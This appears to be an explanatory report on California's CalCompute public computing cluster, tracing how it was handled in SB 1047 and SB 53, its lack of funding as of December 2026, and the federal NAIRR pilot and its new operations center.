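The Legislature was presenting CalCompute as help for academics long before the summer campaign. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, discussed the cluster under the heading of market dynamics and quoted a March Washington Post article on how little computing power universities had. Meta was aiming for 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry had produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics three. Comparing a whole company with one research group exaggerates the gap, but even a hundred groups of that size would have had only 6,800 GPUs.

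The article also quoted Li, who said that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent compared to that of industry". The committee then described CalCompute as the first way in which SB 1047 would address the problem. Li had been talking about the state of AI research, not endorsing a bill, but the Senate was using her words to justify the cluster four months before she attacked SB 1047 without mentioning CalCompute. The committee's argument is the closest match between an academic complaint and the cluster in the bill's history.

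Wiener made a broader case for the cluster. At the launch he said it would "promote the growth of the AI industry" by letting startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. He also expected it to make those systems fit the "values and needs of California communities". The argument is that people who help build a technology can influence what it does. That hope is reasonable if the cluster is large enough to build frontier models, but much less so if researchers could only use it to study or adapt models that companies had already built.

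When opponents said that SB 1047 would harm innovation, however, Wiener pointed to its size threshold. Chamber of Progress had told the Senate committee that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Wiener replied that its duties applied only to "a very small handful" of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that most startups would have no new duties. He did not mention CalCompute, which would have been an obvious reply if he had included it to answer that complaint. This is only one piece of evidence, and he may have used the cluster differently in meetings. But in the printed exchange, he treated it as a benefit of the bill, not as compensation for its drawbacks.

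A smaller provision was more clearly for academics. The pricing rule in the February text would have required operators of large computing clusters to charge every customer according to one public price list. Read strictly, this could have stopped cloud companies from giving universities free or cheap computing. By 20 March Wiener had added an exception that allowed "free, discounted, or preferential access" for academic institutions, public entities and non-commercial research. Nobody recorded who asked for it. The exception fixed a problem that the bill itself had created, but it gave universities no new computing, since companies could already offer them free or discounted access. It later disappeared along with the pricing rule, which did universities no harm because companies didn't need an exception once the rule was gone.

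### The amendments that did respond to critics

Wiener made concessions on SB 1047, and the reasons for some of them are on record. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June amendments narrowed the bill to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified ones, and addressed open-source developers' concerns about the shutdown requirement. In August, Wiener said he had accommodated the open-source community, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Comparable evidence is missing for CalCompute.

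The change that did most to protect universities' own models was a minimum training cost, which few people discussed. The February version of SB 1047 had no such minimum. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and also any model likely to perform about as well on standard tests. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of performance with less computing power, so within a few years a university might have trained a covered model for a modest sum. By 5 June Wiener had added a requirement that the computing power used for training cost more than $100 million. In effect, he wrote his answer to the innovation critics into the bill. Li's fear that the bill would reach academic models would have been much better founded in February than it was in August.

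The shutdown requirement went through several drafts. The February version would have required developers to be able to stop a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Because the text did not say which person, a cautious lawyer could have read it to include copies that strangers had downloaded. An amendment in the spring excluded some models released under open licences, but CalChamber called the exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient.

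The Assembly committee acknowledged in June that the requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. It rewrote the definition so that modified models counted only if the developer controlled them, and promised that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the new definition still listed "a covered model" without that limit, as did the 3 July text. Only the version passed in August added "controlled by a developer" after that phrase. The committee's intention was already clear when Li wrote on 6 August, but the bill's wording at the time gave her more reason to worry than the final version would have.

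Liability for modified models was harder to settle. Before the June hearing, anyone who retrained a model became responsible for it if they used more than 25 per cent of the computing that had trained the original. The committee's version set the limit at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. The committee's staff thought this was strange, because OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to change a model's behaviour. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion. A developer would therefore have to guarantee that a model stayed safe under millions of times more retraining than was needed to change it. The staff doubted that this was possible, which is close to what academic critics were saying. The committee responded by letting a state office revise the limit from 2027.

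In August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million for retraining, which became one of his side's main answers to open-source critics. It would have changed very little at the prices of the time. His office had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, well above the new minimum. The minimum would have begun to protect startups only once computing had become about three times cheaper.

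The new clause was also badly drafted. It counted a retrained copy as a "derivative" of the original model only if the retraining had cost *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, this could leave the original developer with no duties over cheaper copies, which are much more common, and so remove a large part of the academics' objection. Gandhi described the clause the opposite way, saying the original developer was responsible below $10 million, which is presumably what the Legislature meant. A company's lawyers would have been very unlikely to rely on the literal reading when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

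The legal standard became milder too. In February, a developer could avoid the bill's main duties only by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability. By August, the perjury penalty was gone and developers had to take "reasonable care". The July amendments excluded harm from software to which the model had not materially contributed. The final text also excluded harm unless a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it, so publishing weights could still have led to liability.

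Academics also gained some formal influence. The June amendments created a five-member board to oversee the new rules, with one seat for an academic and one for the open-source community. By August the board had nine members, including two academics with expertise in AI, and any change to the thresholds needed its approval. The bill lost an advisory committee on open-source AI at the same time, because it was part of the state office that Wiener removed.

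### Did anyone change sides?

There is no sign that CalCompute changed an academic opponent's position. Chamber of Progress praised the cluster in the spring but opposed the bill both then and in June. Lofgren and Eshoo did much the same in August. Amendments to the safety rules did win some acknowledgement. CalChamber, a leading opponent that did not ask for computing resources, told the Assembly committee in June that recent amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community", though it remained opposed because of the effect on research and startups. After further changes in August, Anthropic gave the bill measured support.

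One university did join the supporters. Chapman University, a private institution in southern California, is on the list of supporters for the June hearing but not the one for April. The committee gave no reason for Chapman's support. Chapman had not been on the list of opponents, so it had not switched sides.

Newsom didn't mention CalCompute when he vetoed SB 1047, but the veto blocked it along with the rest of the bill. Wiener revived the proposal within months. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, shows an early version of SB 53 built around CalCompute and whistleblower protection. The CalCompute section opened in nearly the same words as before and kept its old section number. If the cluster had been only a way to win support for SB 1047's safety rules, Wiener would have had little reason to revive it without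 them. But CalCompute and whistleblower protection were also the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had told him she supported, and he later added duties for frontier developers to SB 53. He may have wanted the cluster for its own sake and also thought it was a good starting point for a new bill.

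## What did SB 53 create, and has it been funded?

SB 53 provided for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, but the consortium can't start work until the Legislature pays for it. As of December 2026, it very probably had no money, no members and no report. The state has paid for other work under the same act. A group of volunteers has tried to raise about $14,000 to write the consortium's report themselves.

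### From the veto to a new bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Newsom's veto. The text that AGORA collected on 5 March had only two parts, the CalCompute consortium and protection for employees who report dangers. The protections applied to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power, and covered risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The bill did not require developers to test models or publish safety plans.

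For the bill's first six months, CalCompute made up about half of it. Wiener may have planned to add safety rules once Newsom's expert group on frontier AI reported, when the bill would already be moving through the Legislature.

The experts published their final report on 17 June, and three weeks later Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the expanded version of 17 July, which was stricter than the one Newsom signed.

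| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | None | Required of large developers | Required of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest civil penalty for breaking the safety rules | No such rules | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who gets whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees, contractors and others | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents |
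| CalCompute | Consortium to write a plan, if funded | Consortium to write a plan, if funded | Consortium to write a plan, if funded |

Amendments removed the bill's audits and cut its maximum penalty by nine-tenths in about two months, but left CalCompute unchanged. Wiener would have gained little by trading the cluster away at that point. The CalCompute section placed no duty on any company and cost the state nothing until somebody funded it, so opponents had no strong reason to demand its removal.

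### The governor's working group

Newsom announced the expert group on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the college of computing at Berkeley. Li had complained in 2024 that universities lacked computing power, and Chayes worked for the university that was supposed to host CalCompute. The group was well placed to ask the state to build a cluster if academics wanted one.

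Its clearest influence was on the disclosure rules. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations summarises the final report as covering transparency, the reporting of harmful incidents, and how to decide which developers a law should cover. The summary doesn't mention public computing. This omission is weak evidence about what a long report contains, but the findings at the start of SB 53 have the same emphasis. They credit the group with "sound principles" and then discuss transparency, whistleblowers and incident reports.

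The California Legislature enacted SB 53's CalCompute section without repeating the academic argument for it. SB 1047's findings had made access to computing for academics and startups one of the state's two goals. None of SB 53's sixteen findings mentions access to computing, and they mention universities only once, in a line praising the state's research.

The UC CalCompute Coalition says that the group's report informed the consortium's structure, but the dates make this unlikely. The bill's March text already provided for a 14-member consortium nearly two weeks before the group released its first report. The Legislature later changed how it divided the seats, and the group may have influenced that change.

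Business groups including CalChamber, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed SB 53. The Appropriations Committee does not report that they objected to CalCompute, and Chamber of Progress had praised the cluster in 2024 while opposing SB 1047. The two Assembly policy committees approved the bill 12–0 and 10–0.

Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor that had promoted the cluster since SB 1047, welcomed it most warmly. Its director, Olle, said CalCompute would help researchers and entrepreneurs who would otherwise be "locked out because of Big Tech's gatekeeping". In another statement, published by the Economic Security Project, Olle said that with the signing "we have an investment in the computing power" for AI that serves the public. The act appropriated no money, so California had not made any such investment.

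### What the act requires of developers and universities

Under SB 53, anyone who starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish certain facts about a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

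Large frontier developers must review their published risk plans every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would also have duties, but the Attorney General could not fine it under this part of the act, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

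The revenue threshold protects startups better than it protects universities. Stanford and the University of California each take in billions of dollars a year, so either would be a "large" developer if it trained a frontier model, assuming the act's word "person" includes a public university. SB 53 also has no minimum training cost, while SB 1047 covered a new model only if training it cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, a university could reach 10^26 operations for much less than that. On this narrow point, SB 53 protects academics less than SB 1047, the bill Li attacked.

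There are two reasons not to overstate this. First, under the natural reading of the definition, developers count only the computing they do themselves, so a laboratory that downloads a frontier model and retrains it slightly is not a frontier developer. Second, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds so that they still describe the frontier, and it must take into account input from academics and the open-source community.

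The duties are also much lighter than those in SB 1047. Wiener addressed two of the main academic objections by leaving out the shutdown requirement and any new liability for what third parties do with published weights. Academics would have benefited from these omissions even if SB 53 had not included a computing cluster.

### The CalCompute section

Section 11546.8 of the Government Code directs a consortium to write a "framework" for the CalCompute computing cluster. The section places the consortium inside the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology, personnel and purchasing departments. CalCompute is supposed to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI by fostering research that benefits the public and giving more people access to computing. The section sets no size, budget or construction date for the cluster.

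SB 53 requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", along with staff to run it and to train and help its users. The state couldn't meet this requirement by giving researchers credits to spend at Amazon or Google. Owning the machines would make the public less dependent on the large cloud companies, which was the co-sponsor's aim, but it would also commit the state to replacing chips as they age. Support staff matter to academics outside computer science, who may have a good use for a cluster but not know how to run a job on one.

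The act favors placing CalCompute within the University of California, but the university does not have to accept it. If the university accepts, it may take private donations for the cluster.

Three authorities choose the members:

- The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four representatives of universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts.
- The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations whose members AI affects.
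- The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from public interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

The secretary, who belongs to the governor's administration, therefore chooses eight of the 14 members. The March version also gave the secretary eight choices, but none had to be an academic. The four reserved seats are a small gain for universities, which share them with national laboratories. Members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid.

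The consortium's report must have seven elements:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
- a governance structure
- rules for using the cluster, including a way to choose users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for strengthening it fairly
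- a detailed description of any proposed partnership or contract with companies and other nongovernmental bodies
- ways of giving priority to the existing public sector workforce

The fourth element matters most to academic researchers. The section does not reserve any computing time for them. It mentions universities only in describing the consortium's membership and the University of California's role as a possible host. A professor could have to compete with startups, hospitals and state agencies for the same chips. That might be the right policy for a public cluster, but even a fully built CalCompute would not necessarily do much for universities.

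The agency must send the report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium dissolves when it does. No body would then be responsible for CalCompute until the Legislature acted again. The UC CalCompute Coalition lists an appropriation, the appointments and the report as the steps that must come before construction. It does not list funding for the machines, which must also come first.

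Subdivision (k), the last sentence of the section, makes all of this conditional on the Legislature first appropriating money. That condition applies to both the consortium and the 1 January 2027 reporting deadline. Without an appropriation, the agency has no duty to report, so it would not break the law by missing the deadline.

### What planning would cost

The Government Operations Agency estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, covering expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. The agency could not break the figure down, but it expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated a range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, which suggests it thought the work might cost less. Members' travel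 and other expenses would add a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

That is a fairly small sum even by SB 53's standards. The Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year enforcing the July version, mostly on eight new staff. Planning CalCompute would have been a one-time cost, slightly more than one year of that enforcement.

The committee warned that running the cluster would bring "unknown but potentially significant" costs to the University of California, which donations might partly offset. It gave no figure, and could hardly have done so before anyone had decided how big the cluster should be. Legislators need the consortium's report to find out what CalCompute would cost, but funding the report could look like a first step towards paying for a project whose cost is still unknown.

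### The position in December 2026

Agencies don't usually announce that a program has gone unfunded, so the evidence on CalCompute's funding is fragmentary. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition said that the Legislature had appropriated no money and that the consortium had no members. The coalition wants the funding and follows the issue closely, so it was likely to know. But it is not an official source, and the Legislature had not yet finished the 2026–27 budget.

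Two Senate budget agendas from that spring also show no sign of funding for CalCompute. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April includes a request from the governor to pay for SB 53, but the money was for the Department of Technology's yearly review of the thresholds. The governor asked for one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary help or consultants, and the committee's staff recommended approval. The agenda's three items for the Government Operations Agency concern a grant program for college teaching, a new civil rights office and a council on education, not CalCompute. By 28 May the agency had five items on the subcommittee's closing agenda, and none of their titles mentions CalCompute.

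Subdivision (k), which let the state enact CalCompute at no cost, may explain the difference. The administration argued that the Department of Technology needed more money to meet its legal deadline of 1 January 2027. CalCompute's report has the same deadline, but the administration could not argue the same for it, because the agency has no duty to write the report until CalCompute is funded.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026), which both houses passed on 1 September, amended the budget. It has an item of $17 million for the Government Operations Agency, all of which is assigned to purposes other than CalCompute, mostly grants to named community and leadership organisations. Money for a computing project could in principle be elsewhere, such as in the University of California's part of the budget, which the bill also amended. But a general grant for campus computers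 would probably not create the consortium, because subdivision (k) requires an appropriation for the purposes of section 11546.8.

There is no sign of a report either. In August, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of required reports, listed a due date but no filing date or title. Appointments would be hard to keep secret, because three separate authorities would have to choose 14 people, several of them from organisations that have lobbied for the cluster. Each piece of evidence has a gap, but together they make it very likely that CalCompute was still unfunded in early December 2026.

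A shortage of money is only a partial explanation. According to the State of California's *California State Budget 2026-27* (2026), revenue had risen since the previous year, and the state planned to put $3.6 billion into its rainy day fund while making some investments, mostly one-time. Assembly Bill No. 113 provides $30 million to strengthen the state's position in quantum technologies and deep space research. The state can therefore also afford $2.5 million for a study of computing.

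Costs in later years could be a better explanation. The state still expected deficits starting in 2028–29, and the forecast had been worse in January, when the governor proposed the budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on spending, recommended rejecting the $4 million college teaching program partly because it would cost money every year. A public cluster would also have annual costs, and they would be much larger.

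None of this shows whether Wiener tried to get the money. The spring agendas mostly list the administration's requests, and a legislator can ask colleagues for funding without leaving a record. If he didn't try, that would suggest CalCompute mattered to him mainly while the bill was pending.

The next regular budget starts in July 2027, six months after the report is due. SB 53 originally allowed about fifteen months from the governor's signature to the deadline. If the Legislature funded the report in July 2027 and allowed the same time, it would be due in autumn 2028, and construction would need another appropriation after that. The University of California may act sooner. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the university is considering its own alternatives to commercial AI products, though it had made no formal proposal by late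 November.

### The volunteers' report

The consortium is not yet in place, but the cluster's supporters have started on the consortium's work. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which describes itself as independent and community-led, invites people to apply for the 14 seats and says it will nominate suitable candidates, although the act gives it no part in the appointments. In May 2026, the coalition's *Coalition Research* listed the seven elements of the report and marked each as in progress.

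That summer the group asked for $13,700 on Manifund, a crowdfunding website: $3,700 for access to language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power. The total is about half of one per cent of the agency's estimate for the official job. The group planned to finish its survey and cost analysis in September, its proposals on governance and use in October, and its work on staffing and partnerships in December, and to deliver the report on 1 January 2027. It also hoped to persuade the Legislature to fund the cluster, which suggests the Legislature had not yet done so.

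The group's appeal is easy to mistake for an official one because the group calls itself CalCompute, the law's name for the cluster, and tells donors that "our report is due to the California legislature" and that it has a "mandate". It also says plainly that it is not a government agency. Under section 11546.8, the report must come from the consortium, and the Government Operations Agency must submit it. A volunteer report has no legal standing and would not bring the section into force.

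Volunteers could still help by surveying existing clusters, comparing cloud prices and studying how other governments share out computing time, which would give legislators some idea of what they were being asked to pay for. A serious cost estimate is harder to produce from outside, because the university would have to supply information about which campus has the space and electrical power for the machines. Only a body with official backing could negotiate terms with a chip supplier. The group also campaigns for the cluster, so legislators would have good reason to check its figures.

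One of the group's research questions is whether renting computing power would be cheaper than owning it. The Legislature has already largely chosen ownership by requiring a platform that is fully owned and hosted. If the volunteers find that renting is cheaper, the Legislature would have to amend section 11546.8 to allow it.

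## What is the National AI Research Resource, and what has it delivered?

Academics asked for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2019, about four years before Wiener published SB 294, so it cannot have begun as a concession to critics of AI safety bills. Its trial version, the NAIRR Pilot, had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, but it is far smaller than the $2.6 billion program a federal task force designed in 2023. The new award for turning the pilot into a lasting program doesn't pay for the computers that researchers use.

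### The campaign for a national research cloud

Li and John Etchemendy, her co-director at Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, called for a "National Research Cloud" in late 2019, according to Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*. They made the case again the following March in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), writing that public researchers lacked both computing power and large datasets. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, which they thought was more than academics could afford for a single project. SB 1047's cost threshold, set four years later, was almost 70 times that amount.

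Li and Etchemendy wanted the government to set up a task force from universities, agencies and industry to plan the cloud. They had won the support of the presidents and provosts of 22 universities for a joint letter to the President and Congress, but held the letter back when the pandemic began. They argued that public computing would keep the country competitive, train more AI researchers and allow work in the public interest, such as using Medicare data to reduce health costs. They didn't present the cloud as compensation for the costs of regulation.

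VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that two large cloud companies, Amazon Web Services and Google, also backed the bill to create the task force. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired a national commission on AI, supported the plan as well. Critics later asked whether the companies expected to become suppliers to the resource.

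Congress created the task force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to study whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and how the government should establish and sustain one. The study came first, and academics got computing three years later. California also put a study first for CalCompute.

### The task force's plan

The task force had 12 members, divided equally among universities, government and private organisations. They included Li; Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business; Dan Stanzione, head of the Texas Advanced Computing Center; and Michael Norman of UC San Diego. Some members therefore came from organisations that could later supply or run the program, though people without such ties would probably have known less about operating large computers.

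The NAIRR Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. The task force expected each set of resources to last six years, and proposed investing $750 million every two years so that some of the equipment would always be recent. Running the program would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

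The total is a little over $430 million a year. In an earlier essay, *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li had proposed between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Even the task force's ambitious version was less than half the low end of that range.

The task force distinguished between *capacity*, the ability to serve many users, and *capability*, the ability to train the most demanding models. A thousand small machines could provide plenty of capacity but no capability. The task force wanted both, including at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. Training a model of that size could reach the California bills' threshold, so the task force was aiming for the scale of the largest commercial models.

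The members worried that a single agency would build the program around its own mission, so they proposed that a steering committee of senior officials from several agencies set its direction. Most members favoured the National Science Foundation (NSF) as the administrative home. An independent organisation would handle daily operations, while universities, national laboratories and companies would provide most of the computers with federal funding. Researchers would access them through one website.

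The task force also suggested starting a pilot while Congress and the agencies arranged the full program. NSF opened one in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, a few weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047. When Li criticized that bill in August, a small version of the program she had asked for was already running.

### How a researcher gets computing time

The pilot runs largely on existing machines and donations. Federal agencies offer time on supercomputers they already fund, many of them at universities. Companies and nonprofits offer cloud computing, specialised hardware, software or access to their models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors.

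*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step process for an ordinary research project.

1. The applicant checks that the project is eligible. It must involve AI, everyone on it must work through an organisation based in the United States, and the team must make its results openly available. Only a few resources require US citizenship.
2. The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, explaining the scientific goal, how much computing it needs and why, what technical help the team wants, and who will do the work.
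3. At least two reviewers assess the proposal. They consider whether it fits the program's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the resources and is ready to use them. Reviews take place about once a month.
4. A committee matches the selected projects to machines or services. Every organisation that contributes resources has a representative on it, and the committee may reduce a request or move it elsewhere. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the program to hide their proposals from the companies.
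5. The program notifies successful applicants within three months, and setting up their access takes another one to three weeks. They then have up to 12 months to use the resources and must report on their progress.

Universities are the main users, but NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists nonprofits, government bodies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. Teachers can apply for resources for a course. Applicants who need only a short test on one machine can use a quicker route and get a decision in two weeks. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", in which their staff work closely with selected research teams.

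The program doesn't set a general upper limit on requests. It provides resources such as supercomputer time rather than research funding, and it expects applicants to have other money for the work itself, including graduate students' salaries.

### What an allocation contains

Allocations vary widely in size. Yun Huang, a professor at the University of Illinois, received one of the smaller ones, $15,000 in computing resources, according to the university's School of Information Sciences (*Faculty receive support for AI-related projects from new pilot program*, 2025).

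Larger projects usually ask for GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for an hour. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for 200 training runs. The applicants knew from earlier work that one run took about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip one generation older than the H100, so they needed about 100,000 GPU-hours. They asked for half of that on A100s and planned to do the other half of the work on a different type of chip that they expected to be twice as fast. The A100 share equals almost six chips running day and night for a year, a large amount for a small laboratory but very little for an AI company.

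Michael and Middelkoop, who work for the university networking organisation Internet2, call that estimate excellent because a reviewer can follow the arithmetic. They contrast it with a request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. That applicant mentioned earlier experiments of about 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours but never explained how they added up to the total.

In a third sample, the applicants run a public data service with about a million users a month. They request credit rather than hardware, so that OpenAI's GPT-4o can answer users' questions, and estimate the cost at about $16,000 for a year. In a teaching example, 150 students each get 20 hours on a large GPU for a final project, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total.

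Even a modest allocation helps some researchers. Feng Liu, an assistant professor at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, develops computational tools to locate the part of the brain that causes a patient's seizures. Liu told Government Technology that his group had relied on a small number of local GPUs before it joined the pilot. Like Liu, many of the program's users work in medicine, biology or engineering and want to apply AI to a specific problem rather than compete with OpenAI.

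### How much the pilot has delivered

The first 35 projects to get access, in 2024, included research on language model safety and on using AI to identify agricultural pests. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 27 of them would use NSF-funded machines and eight would use Department of Energy machines.

In its first 18 months, the program connected more than 400 research teams and educators with resources, and by the winter of 2025–26 it had supported more than 500 projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. In September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The two totals are compatible because the second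 includes educators.

The task force estimated that about 2,000 computer science faculty had published at least one AI paper since 2016. Comparing that figure with the pilot's 800 projects is rough, because many of the pilot's users belong to other departments and some have had more than one project. Still, 800 projects are enough to reach a substantial part of American academic AI research. The project count is a poor measure of how much computing each team got, because a project with $15,000 of resources counts the same as one with 50,000 GPU-hours.

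Demand has exceeded the number of awards. Around the start of the pilot's second year, the program had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350 projects, a little under 60%. The final acceptance rate may differ because reviewers had probably not finished with all the requests. Some proposals may also have failed because they were weak or incomplete, not because the program had run out of chips. There is no comparable figure for late 2026.

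*The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the most useful estimate of the pilot's early capacity, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips. The UC CalCompute Coalition uses the same figure, so it did not choose a low number of its own to make the case for a Californian cluster.

The number is, if anything, higher than what researchers could use. Most of the machines were available to the pilot for only part of the year, and many were already nearly full with other scientific work. CSET notes that only part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, was open to NAIRR users, but it could not tell how much this reduced the total.

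The collection of machines has also changed. The list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 includes newer systems but not Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer that was among the largest in CSET's estimate. The five federally supported systems with the most modern Nvidia chips together had 1,360 H100s or closely related chips, including 608 at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and 456 in Illinois. Other systems on the list had about 900 A100s. Some of the machines also serve researchers through ACCESS, an older NSF program, so these totals are again higher than NAIRR's own share.

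Company donations add to this, though not always by as much as they seem to. The cloud company Voltage Park announced in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it would donate one million H100 GPU-hours, about the same as running 114 chips continuously for a year. That is generous to the researchers who receive it, but it is about 2 per cent of CSET's estimate of the initial capacity.

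### From pilot to operations center

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF kept it going and began preparing a successor. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended a lasting organisation to run NAIRR, so the program had support from presidents of both parties. But Congress had not authorised a full-scale version when NSF announced its plans in September 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

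NSF asked for proposals, due in February 2026, to establish a NAIRR Operations Center. On 1 September it gave the award to UC San Diego's San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The University of California is therefore leading the national program's operations. It is also the preferred host under SB 53 for the state cluster, which doesn't yet have an official plan.

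NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered a single award of up to $35 million in total over up to five years, and Bruch confirms that San Diego received $35 million over five years. This averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought the operating organisation would need. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly put the award at $35 million annually for up to five years, which would be as much as $175 million.

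The center will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and gradually take over work from the teams running the pilot. It will also connect NAIRR with scientific datasets and set up a forum where users can say what they need. NSF will review its performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

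NSF bars the center from spending the award on research projects, on buying or operating the main machines that researchers use, or on competitions to choose new suppliers. The $35 million should therefore make the existing computing easier to find and use, which matters for a biologist who has never run a job on a supercomputer, but it won't shorten the queue if the machines are full.

New hardware would have to come from other budgets. Stanzione expects NAIRR users to benefit from the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large national project that his center leads. The operations center will also coordinate with a program of regional AI hubs, for which NSF has about $100 million, less than a twentieth of the task force's budget for resources. A typical hub would receive between $4 million and $12 million over five years, and each state or group of states can have only one.

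Meanwhile, NSF began cancelling research grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged that they focused too heavily on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that some of the cancelled grants funded work on deepfake detection and other aspects of AI.

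These cuts can reduce the value of NAIRR even if its computing resources stay the same. Because the pilot expects researchers to bring their own funding, a team that loses its grant may no longer be able to pay the people who would use its allocation. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that she welcomed public computing but wanted safeguards for researchers' independence from the governments that fund it. Her concern is reasonable because the same agency can give a team computing time and cancel its grant.

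### Does NAIRR strengthen the companies it is supposed to balance?

The main objection to NAIRR, raised by researchers, was that it would make large technology companies more powerful. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against building shared computing. They argued that for years to come only the large companies could supply enough computing for the kind of AI research the program had in mind, so the government would license it from them, paying them to expand through a project meant to "democratize" AI.

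This is a kind of entrenchment complaint about public computing rather than regulation. The two institutes also thought NAIRR would make the companies harder to regulate. They pointed out that a cloud company supplies the tools and software environments researchers use, as well as the chips. If a generation of students learns to work in those environments, the company gains influence over the field even if the students never pay for anything.

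There was some evidence for their suspicion. Amazon and Google had backed the task force bill, and Etchemendy seemed to favor renting from the companies. He had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because the equipment would be obsolete within a few years, while commercial cloud providers kept theirs up to date.

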